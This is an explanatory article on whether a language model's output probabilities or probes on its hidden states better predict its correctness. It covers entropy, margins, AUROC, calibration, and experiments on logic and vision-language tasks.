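# Output probabilities and hidden states as predictors of a language model's success

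## Two ways to predict whether a language model will succeed

A language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a question, a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so users want an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, preferably before the model writes it. Researchers have tried two ways to get this estimate. The first uses the model's output probabilities. At every step of writing, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and low or scattered probabilities may be a sign that the answer is wrong. The second uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers from which it computes those probabilities. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden states from labelled examples to distinguish successes from failures.

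Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) note in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that claims that models "know more than they show" are now common. The usual evidence for these claims is a probe that beats the output probabilities. Judging that evidence requires knowing what the probe predicted, what the researchers compared it with, and what information each method could use.

### From prompt to probabilities

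A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using what the layer below computed at that position and at earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. A small model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per hidden state produces almost three million of these numbers for a 100-token prompt.

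To choose the next token, the model uses only the hidden state at the top layer and the last position, $h_L$. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for each token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$z_v = u_v^\top h_L, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

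The model then takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to $p$, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* that a model which samples its answers has a nonzero chance of writing a wrong one, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

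Hidden states exist as soon as the model has processed the prompt. A probe can therefore make its prediction before the model writes a single token, and such a prediction is pre-generation. The probabilities of an answer's tokens come into being only as the answer does. (The probabilities for the *first* token are an exception, since the model computes them from the prompt alone.)

### What the output probabilities offer

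The most direct output statistic is the probability of the whole answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, compute it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each one conditional on the question $x$ and on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so most people add logarithms instead:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

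Take an answer of three tokens to which the model gave probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36, and the log-probability is ln 0.36 = −1.02. A longer answer nearly always has a lower total, simply because it has more factors below one, and that makes totals poor for comparing a short answer with a long one. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging before it takes the exponential:

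$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

The three tokens have a perplexity of exp(1.02/3) = 1.41, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens at each step. An answer that repeats the same three probabilities has a log-probability of −2.04 but the same perplexity.

Averaging can hide uncertainty about the one token that determines whether an answer is correct. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens, of which nineteen are stock phrasing with probability 0.99 each and one, the name that the question asked for, has probability 0.5. The perplexity is about 1.05, which looks like near-certainty even though the model was very unsure of the name.

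Entropy measures something different again. It ignores which token the model chose and describes how widely the next-token distribution spreads:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms of the entropy are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which sum to 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10, and a single token with all the probability would give zero. Entropy is low when the model is confident, whether its answer is right or wrong.

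When a question has two permitted answers, say YES and NO, the margin is often the handiest statistic. It is the difference between their logits, and because the two probabilities share a denominator it is also the logarithm of their ratio:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}})^\top h_L = \log\frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{NO})}$$

If a model gives YES a probability of 0.7 and NO a probability of 0.2, the margin is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Villuri and colleagues use this margin for their logic questions. A model that chooses greedily between the two tokens answers YES whenever the margin is positive, so its answer reveals only the margin's sign. The size can also matter, because a model that answers YES to everything may still give larger margins to the cases where YES is right.

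All four statistics measure the probability of particular words, which can differ greatly from the probability that a claim is right. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about someone who had practised for months for a driving exam. The language model gave the reference answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04, but gave the paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94. A low probability may mean that the model cannot answer the question, or only that it gives a higher probability to another wording of the same answer.

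### How to train a probe

To get labels for training a probe, the researcher runs the model on questions with known answers and scores each response against the reference answer. In Liu and colleagues' general form, the score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a translation can get partial credit, but for most questions it is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With each score, the researcher stores a hidden state $h$ from one layer and one token position. The probe then learns to predict the score from the hidden state.

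A linear probe forms a weighted sum and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$. An MLP probe (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) puts a layer with a nonlinear function $\phi$ in between:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \hat{s}_{\text{MLP}} = \sigma\left(w_2^\top \phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\right)$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The MLP can pick up patterns that a weighted sum can't express. But the more a probe can compute, the less its success shows about what the model had already computed, which is one reason so many researchers keep using linear probes.

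A linear probe on 1,024 numbers has 1,025 adjustable parameters. With a thousand or so labelled examples, it can fit its training data almost perfectly by chance, so only its performance on examples held out of training counts. How the examples are split also matters. Villuri and colleagues used 30 logical proof structures, each written out in 20 different subject areas. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this until each structure had served as the test. If they had split the examples at random, every structure would have appeared in the training data, and the probe could have scored better by recognising it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, and similarly kept all the questions about one picture on the same side of the split.

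Researchers must also choose which layer to use. A researcher who tries every layer on the test data and reports the best result is in effect training on the test data. Villuri and colleagues instead chose the layer within each round, using only the training structures. For their smallest model, they chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and this stricter procedure changed the result by no more than 0.001. Choosing the layer on the test data would therefore have done no harm in their case, but it could easily distort the result with fewer examples or a less stable signal.

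The last token of the prompt is the natural place to probe when predicting success before the model answers. Probing a token of the answer lets the prediction take account of what the model wrote. Even when the two probes score similarly, only the first shows that success can be predicted in advance.

None of this shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Fedzechkina and colleagues repeat the standard warning that a probe measures whether information is available in a representation, and that the model may well compute its answer without using that information.

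### Ranking and calibration

Most of the experiments evaluate their predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a model answers four questions. Its two right answers have scores of 0.99 and 0.96, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.97 and 0.92. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The right answer scores higher in three of them, all except the pair of 0.96 and 0.97, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

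If the 0.97 were 0.93 instead, both right answers would outrank both wrong ones, and the AUROC would rise to 1.0. But the scores would still be far too high as probabilities, averaging 0.95 when only half of the answers are right. A user who accepted every answer with a score above 0.5 would accept all four. To accept only the right ones, the user would have to know to set the threshold at 0.945.

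What is missing is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual measure, which Jiang and colleagues take over from earlier work on image classifiers and other networks, is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by their confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

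$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten bins, all four answers fall into the top one, and the calibration error is |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.45, even though the ranking is perfect. Conversely, a predictor that returns 0.5 for every question is perfectly calibrated if the model gets half of them right, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues found that the question-answering models of 2020 were severely miscalibrated. One model, when asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 among four options and "photosynthesis" 0.00. After fine-tuning for calibration, it gave photosynthesis 0.83. Applying a strictly increasing function to a score doesn't change its ranking, so a researcher with some labelled examples can often repair the calibration of a score that ranks well, but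 can't fix a bad ranking this way. Low accuracy at a fixed threshold is therefore weak evidence that a signal is absent, because the score may still rank well.

### Four things a predictor might predict

"Whether the model will succeed" can mean several things, and papers are not always careful about which. Liu and colleagues have an illustration that helps to separate them. A model answers one question three times, and its answers are Paris, Paris and London. If Paris is right, the model's rate of success on the *question* is about two in three. That rate belongs to the model and the question together, and one can try to predict it before any answer exists. (The literature sometimes writes it P(IK), for "I know".)

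The correctness of a *given answer* is another matter: it is 1 for Paris and 0 for London. Liu and colleagues define their own task this way, as a function of both the question $x$ and the response $y$:

$$g(x, y) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[s(y, y_{\text{true}}) \mid x, y\right]$$

Here $s$ is the score of the response against the true answer. A predictor that uses only the question must assign the same number to the responses "Paris" and "London", so it cannot reach a perfect AUROC on this target if the model sometimes answers "Paris" and sometimes "London" to the same question.

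The truth of a *statement* does not depend on the model's performance. "London is the capital of France" is false no matter who wrote it. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may help check a model's answers, but researchers still have to show that it works on sentences the model itself produced, including the false ones.

Finally, a predictor can estimate accuracy on a whole *task*, such as the share of a thousand exam questions a model will get right. Its errors on single questions can cancel out. The predictor that always returned 0.5 would have forecast the exam result exactly, even though it was useless for choosing between questions.

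Confusing the last target with the others can make a predictor look better than it is. If a model gets 90% of an easy task right and 10% of a hard one, a predictor that only recognises which task a question comes from has an AUROC of 0.90 on an equal mix of the two, but 0.50 within either task. A high AUROC on a mixed set of questions may therefore come partly or entirely from the mixing.

### What differs between a probe and raw entropy

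In a typical experiment, a researcher trains a probe on hidden states, computes the entropy or perplexity of the same answers, and finds that the probe has the higher AUROC. The probe's advantage could come from any of three differences between the predictors, so it doesn't by itself show that the hidden states hold information that the output lacks. The probe reads from a different place, often a middle layer or another token. It uses a thousand or more numbers, whereas entropy is a single number. It has also been trained on labels that mark success on the same kind of question, while entropy is computed without labels.

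The labels are the easiest of these to equalise. One can train a classifier on the output statistics, using the same examples as the probe, to get a trained output statistic. Liu and colleagues build this comparison into their method, which has a "white-box" version that uses hidden states and a "grey-box" version that learns from entropies and probabilities alone. Jiang and colleagues had earlier trained decision trees on the model's confidence, the entropy over the candidate answers, the perplexity of the question and the lengths of the texts. If a probe beats raw entropy by a wide margin but a trained output statistic by a narrow one, most of its lead over raw entropy came from the labels.

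Compression loses information when someone keeps only the top few logits, reduces the logits to an entropy or a margin, or looks only at the chosen token. Computing the logits from the hidden state loses no information as long as the unembedding matrix has full rank. The logits are a linear function of the hidden state, and a vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so anyone who has all the logits and the matrix can solve for $h_L$ exactly.

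Fedzechkina and colleagues measured this loss. They showed three vision-language models a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. Then they trained probes on the hidden states, on the two highest logits (in practice those for yes and no), and on larger and larger sets of top logits. All the probes were trained with labels, so the third difference does not affect the comparison. The two top logits mostly reflected things relevant to the answer, such as noise in the picture. Larger sets also revealed properties the question didn't ask about, such as the material of a sphere when the question mentioned only its colour. These probes predicted the content of a picture rather than the model's success, and information about success may survive the compression better or worse. Still, two logits and several hundred contain very different information, so it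 is risky to treat "the output" as a single source.

Villuri and colleagues give a mathematical bound for the same chain. When the model must choose between two tokens, the final hidden state determines the margin, and the margin determines the answer. The best possible prediction from the margin therefore cannot be better than the best possible prediction from the final hidden state. An actual probe fitted to a few hundred examples can still predict less accurately than the margin alone, because fitting the probe means estimating a thousand weights.

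The third difference is where in the model the predictor gets its information. A probe at a middle layer might do better than one at the final layer because later layers have changed the relevant information into a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or because the chosen position holds information that never reaches the last position. Testing this requires comparing the probe with both a probe on the final state and a trained predictor that uses an output statistic. Few studies include all of these, so it is often unclear which of the three differences explains a reported gap.

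### Who can see what

The choice of predictor also depends on what a model's owner lets people see.

| Level of access | What the user gets | What the user can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The answer | Agreement among repeated answers |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The k likeliest tokens at each step | Log-probability and perplexity; the margin, if both candidates are on the list; entropy only roughly |
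| All logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Every output statistic, exactly |
| Hidden states, with the model's weights | Vectors from all layers and positions | Everything above, and probes |

Someone who sees only a model's text can still estimate the probability of a short answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears, but this is slow and costs money.

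Fedzechkina and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that many interfaces to frontier models expose the top 20 logits. The companies' own documentation for the leading commercial models describes more limited access. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a field with the log-probability of each output token and a list of alternatives. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which turns off reasoning before the answer. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no log-probabilities.

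Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this compatibility layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the corresponding field empty. Google has also restricted log-probabilities in newer Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although 2.5 Flash had, and was told that the 3.X models are meant to work this way. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer posted the error message that began to appear one day on the preview versions, where the feature had previously worked.

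None of these services provides hidden states, so researchers who want them use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face's server program for such models normally returns log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, not the full set of logits, according to an answer in the company's forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*. Researchers who need the full logits or hidden states have to run the model in their own code.

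Liu and colleagues propose a method for closed models, whose hidden states are unavailable. They give the closed model's question and answer to a second, open model and train the probe on the open model's hidden states. The two models need not be related, since the second only has to process the text. When the probe works well, it must be detecting signs of error in the question and answer themselves, because it has no access to anything else.

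## A logic test that follows the verdict from hidden state to answer

A probe on a model's hidden states can sometimes recover the right answer to a yes-or-no question that the model answers wrongly. Villuri and colleagues wanted to find out where the right answer is lost between the hidden states and the written answer. They gave models logic problems with exact labels and compared how well a probe on the hidden states, the margin between the YES and NO logits, and the written answer each separated valid conclusions from invalid ones.

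Their probe predicts whether a conclusion is valid. That is a fact about the problem, whereas the model's own success also depends on what the model answers. (For the smallest model the two coincide, but only because it answers YES every time and so is right exactly when the conclusion is valid.)

### 1,200 conclusions and a single answer

The 30 proof structures come from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), and each has 8 to 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them as abstract templates and then reworded them for topics such as weather or sports. Villuri and colleagues used the 600 English versions. In each prompt, they listed the premises, stated a candidate conclusion and asked whether it followed, allowing only YES or NO as an answer.

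Each version appears twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion that differs by a single edit. In 527 of the 600 altered conclusions, the edit turns a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. Another 46 replace one thing with another from the premises, and 27 exchange parts between the two halves of an "and" sentence. For example, if the true conclusion is that an application builds and a module passes its tests, the altered one is that the module builds and the application passes its tests. Most of these 27 use the same words as the true conclusion. Because a language model wrote the edits and might have left a recognisable trace, the researchers added 503 altered conclusions generated by fixed rules.

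Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, answered YES to all 1,703 conclusions, so its accuracy on the balanced set of 1,200 was 50%. Listing the options in the other order made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, so that YES became the right answer for an altered conclusion, accuracy fell to 38%. The model now answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were for altered conclusions, where NO was wrong. An altered conclusion evidently pushed the model towards NO whether or not the question was negated.

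The same push is much clearer in the margin. On the 1,200 trials where every answer was YES, the margin ranked valid conclusions above altered ones with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. A linear probe reached 0.964 on proof structures that were not in its training data. The difference was 0.076, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.096. The interval comes from resampling whole structures, because the 40 trials built on each structure are not independent.

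The probe probably didn't rely on wording alone, because simple measures of the text did much worse. Word overlap between premises and conclusion had an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier trained on the output of a general-purpose text encoder had 0.642. Probes on Qwen's first four layers reached at most 0.60, while those from layer 16 onwards reached about 0.95, so the model must compute most of the distinction after the first four layers.

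But part of what the model computes is probably how plausible the conclusion is on its own. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, and with the premises of a different problem it reached 0.828. Without premises, it scored 0.933 on negated sentences, which often look odd on their own. The cleanest evidence comes from 46 conclusions in which the edit swapped who did what to whom but kept the words and grammar. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Those hidden states must reflect what follows from the premises, though 46 conclusions is a small sample for a general claim.

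### A threshold in the wrong place

The margin can rank conclusions well even when the answer is always YES. For example, two valid and two invalid conclusions can all have positive margins, with larger margins for the valid ones.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
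| Valid | 2.1 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 1.2 | YES (wrong) | NO |

With the threshold at 0, the model answers YES all four times and is right twice. The valid conclusion has the larger margin in three of the four valid-invalid pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Moving the threshold to 2.0 changes the last answer to NO and raises accuracy to 75%. The answer to the invalid conclusion at 2.6 is still wrong, and any threshold high enough to correct it would also change the answer to the valid conclusion at 2.1 to NO.

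Villuri and colleagues describe how far the threshold is from the data by dividing the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins:

$$\text{offset} = \frac{\bar{m}}{s_m}$$

In the example, the mean is 2.3 and the standard deviation is 0.80, which gives an offset of +2.9. For Qwen3-0.6B, the offset was +4.6, meaning that the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point at which the answer would change. None of the 1,200 margins fell below that point.

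Subtracting the same number from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The researchers fitted this number by holding out one proof structure at a time, as they had for the probe. It was about 2.93, so a conclusion was classed as valid only when Qwen rated YES at least about nineteen times as probable as NO. This threshold can be set without labelled examples if the share of valid conclusions is known. Half were valid here, so the researchers set the threshold at the median margin and again got 81.0%.

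In ordinary use, nobody knows what share of a model's claims is valid, and the right threshold depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the question gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with similar offsets, but only 63% to 75% on phrasings whose offsets differed by about two standard deviations. An older method, which estimates the model's bias from prompts that replace the real content with a meaningless placeholder, gave 55.9%.

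Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. On 1,120 trials, the examples changed the offset from +4.64 to +0.01 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Because the model ranked the conclusions about as well without the examples, the gain in accuracy doesn't show that they taught it logic. Accuracy was higher still, at 90.2%, when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. This was better than any threshold on the original margin and about equal to the probe's 89.8%. Villuri and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds computation, but they did not test how.

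Psychologists have long separated these two sources of error in human judgement. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard definitions, which use the hit rate $H$ (the share of valid conclusions that get a YES) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (the share of invalid ones that do):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two kinds of case, and the criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold between them. For a model that always answers YES, both rates are 1 and $z$ is infinite, so the first formula becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The margins are needed because this model's sensitivity can't be calculated from its answers.

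### Larger models and other prompts

The gap between probe and margin nearly disappears in larger models of the same family. In the table, "free answer" means the model generated its answer without restrictions, and "forced choice" means the researchers took whichever of YES and NO was more likely.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
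| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when answering freely, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. It got 93.7% of the others right.

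At 8B, the interval for the probe's lead only just excludes zero. The lead is far smaller than the 40% relative gap between internal and output scores that Villuri and colleagues cite from work on factual recall, though the two figures measure different things. The comparison between the probe and the margin is fairer than many, because the margin is a single number, and using labels to fit a threshold would not have changed how it ranks the trials or improved its AUROC. Labels can matter more for other output statistics. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of physics questions, found trained entropy statistically indistinguishable from a probe.

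Even a small lead in accuracy can help catch errors. The 4B model got 82 answers wrong, and the probe had the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe was right on 95.0% of all trials, so it must have been wrong on about 30 that the model answered correctly. A user who distrusted every answer the probe disagreed with would therefore have flagged about 82 answers, 52 of them wrong. These counts are more informative about the model's own success than the AUROC of 0.989, which measures how well the probe predicts validity.

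Villuri and colleagues also varied the prompt. They combined five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options, which made 120 configurations. In the 90 where the answer words had a suitable meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of this is arithmetic, because a large enough offset makes every answer the same, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced set. Rewording the prompt changed the offset much more than the ranking. After the researchers fitted a threshold for each configuration, the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy across prompts fell from 0.107 to 0.022.

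In this family, the bias towards YES seems to come from small size rather than from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, even though that training rewards agreeable answers. Before that training, Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of +2.6 and answered YES to nearly everything, while the 4B version had an offset of −0.2. The study's models have at most 8 billion parameters, and its problems are synthetic and in English, so the trend may not continue in much larger models or on messier questions.

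### What the last step can lose

The mathematical bound on prediction from the margin $m$ follows from the chain between the final hidden state $h_L$ and the answer $A$ when only two tokens are allowed:

$$h_L \;\longrightarrow\; m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}})^\top h_L \;\longrightarrow\; A = \operatorname{sign}(m)$$

Suppose someone has a rule $f$ that predicts validity from the answer. Anyone with the margin can take its sign and apply the same rule, so the best prediction from the margin is at least as good. Anyone with the hidden state can compute the margin and use whatever rule works best on that. For validity $V$ and any loss function $\ell$ that penalises wrong predictions, it follows that

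$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(V, g(h_L)\bigr) \;\le\; \min_g \mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(V, g(m)\bigr) \;\le\; \min_g \mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(V, g(A)\bigr)$$

This is the data-processing argument that information about validity can shrink at each step but never grow. It applies to the best possible rule, however hard that rule is to compute, and a linear probe is far more limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain all the information about the enemy's plans, but a reader can't use it until someone decrypts them. Computation can therefore create usable information for a reader with limited computing power. Similarly, a linear probe may do better on a late layer than on an early one, even though the late layer has no new information about the prompt.

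The argument also starts from the *final* hidden state at the position where the model chooses its answer. For Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues took the probe's input from layer 18, at the position of the answer token. That state is not on the route from $h_L$ to $A$, so the probe's lead of 0.076 doesn't directly measure what the last step loses. Comparing directions measures that loss more closely. Along the direction that the 0.6B model uses for its margin, valid and altered conclusions lay 1.72 standard deviations apart, against 2.28 along the best direction a probe could find. For the 4B model, both figures were 3.74. Thus only the smaller model's output weights pointed somewhat away from the best direction.

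### From log-probabilities back to the hidden state

The margin is a single number, but a user with access to every log-probability has far more. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved that the next-token probabilities determine the logits up to one constant, which is added to all of them. The constant cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of a reference token $r$ from that of another token $v$:

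$$\log p(v) - \log p(r) = z_v - z_r = (u_v - u_r)^\top h_L$$

Each difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with known weights if one has the unembedding matrix. For a hidden state of $D$ numbers, $D$ differences give a system of $D$ linear equations. Write $a$ for the list of differences and $B$ for the matrix with rows $u_v - u_r$:

$$a = B\,h_L, \qquad h_L = B^{-1}a \quad \text{if } B \text{ has full rank}$$

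*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves this linear relation. Even if the matrix is unknown, the differences equal the hidden state up to a linear map, as long as that map has full rank.

In a toy model with three tokens and two numbers in its hidden state, the logit of token A is the first number, the logit of B is the second, and the logit of C is always zero. A hidden state of (2, 1) gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithm of 0.665/0.090 is 2 and the logarithm of 0.245/0.090 is 1, so these logarithms recover the hidden state. The logit margin between A and B is 1, but a hidden state of (5, 4) would give the same margin. Someone who keeps only the margin can't distinguish the two hidden states, although they give token C very different probabilities.

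Any weighted sum of the final hidden state is also a weighted sum of these differences, since $w^\top h_L = (w^\top B^{-1})\,a$. Every linear probe on the final hidden state therefore has an exact equivalent that uses only log-probabilities. If a probe beats an output statistic, either reducing the log-probabilities to an entropy, a margin or a short list discarded information that the probe uses, or the probe is using another layer or position.

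To look at other layers, researchers often apply the model's output weights to them as if they were the last, a technique known as the logit lens. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives it as

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\bigl(h^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer. The result is a set of logits for every layer $\ell$, and so also a margin for every layer, with no training needed. The tuned lens adds a trained linear map for each layer, fitted so that the result matches the model's final output. Both lenses look for what a layer would say about the next token. A probe can use directions that have no effect on the next token, so it may succeed where both lenses fail.

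A probe's failure, on the other hand, is only weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers extracted a vector from examples of a task and added it to a model's hidden states to make the model perform that task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector changed the output as intended even though the logit lens, the tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

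### How much a few logits retain

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple asked their models yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, and the results give an idea of how quickly information disappears as one keeps fewer logits. Some of the pictures were computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, both clean and with three types of noise. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for one of their three models, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged so that each category counts equally. The columns after the first concern the object in the question.

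| What the probe could use | Type of noise | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Roughly 500 to 600 top logits | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Roughly 30 to 40 top logits | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Only the 20 highest logits for each question | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
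| The top two logits | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

A few hundred logits were almost as informative as the best hidden state about the object in the question, but less informative about the rest of the picture. The typical error in estimating the number of other objects was 0.60 from the hidden state, 0.84 from the few hundred logits, 1.78 from the top two logits and 2.00 from guessing.

Fedzechkina and colleagues' figures are weaker than their claim that even the top two logits predict the level and type of noise with high accuracy. With the two logits, the error for the level of noise in the drawn scenes was 0.77 or 0.78 in all three models, on a scale where guessing gives 1.00. For the type of noise, accuracy was between 0.37 and 0.51. Noise makes these models change their answers from yes to no, so the two logits respond to it, but they carry little information about what kind of noise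 it is.

The experiment also used the tuned lens to follow the logits for yes and no through every layer, which gives two numbers per layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on these numbers had an accuracy of 0.62 for the object's colour and 0.93 for its shape. A probe on the same number of top logits from the final layer alone was more accurate, at 0.85 and 0.98.

### Miscalibrated, misaligned or absent

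From the comparison of probe and margin, Villuri and colleagues derive a test for models whose answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misaligned | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Equally low | Neither |

On the logic problems, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. Its margin was well above 0.5, and the probe's advantage over it was small.

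A second task checks that the test can also give a null result. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two up, and the model must judge whether it ends at a stated position. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path with the same number of moves, so true and false positions look alike, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Plausibility therefore can't help here the way it did with the logic problems.

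Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the diagnosis is "absent", or at least the probe found very little. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. By Villuri and colleagues' own table, this result looks closer to misalignment, because the margin's AUROC exceeded chance by less than half as much as the probe's, though they treat it as a smaller version of the logic result. The larger Qwen3-1.7B fits the threshold account better. Its margin scored 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

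The table leaves out the remaining 30 prompt configurations, in which the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed near 50% after the correction. Reversing the sign of the margin would have given an AUROC of 0.97, but that requires knowing that the sign is wrong.

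Reversed rankings also occur with ordinary answer words. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, objects to the threshold account on these grounds. One of his experiments used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as the true statement that a certain Indian city is not in China, and asked models whether each was true or false. He tested models before and after the training that makes them assistants. Before it, probes separated true from false perfectly in all six models. Two of the models answered "False" almost every time, which looks like Qwen's problem in reverse. But behind those answers, the margin of OLMo 2 had a sensitivity of only 0.80, and that of Apertus had −0.88. Laubrock derives sensitivity from the AUROC:

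$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC})$$

The two values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.27. The second means that Apertus preferred "True" more strongly for false statements than for true ones. Training on example dialogues raised the sensitivities to 3.36 and 4.54, the latter being the highest value the test could measure, while the probes stayed perfect.

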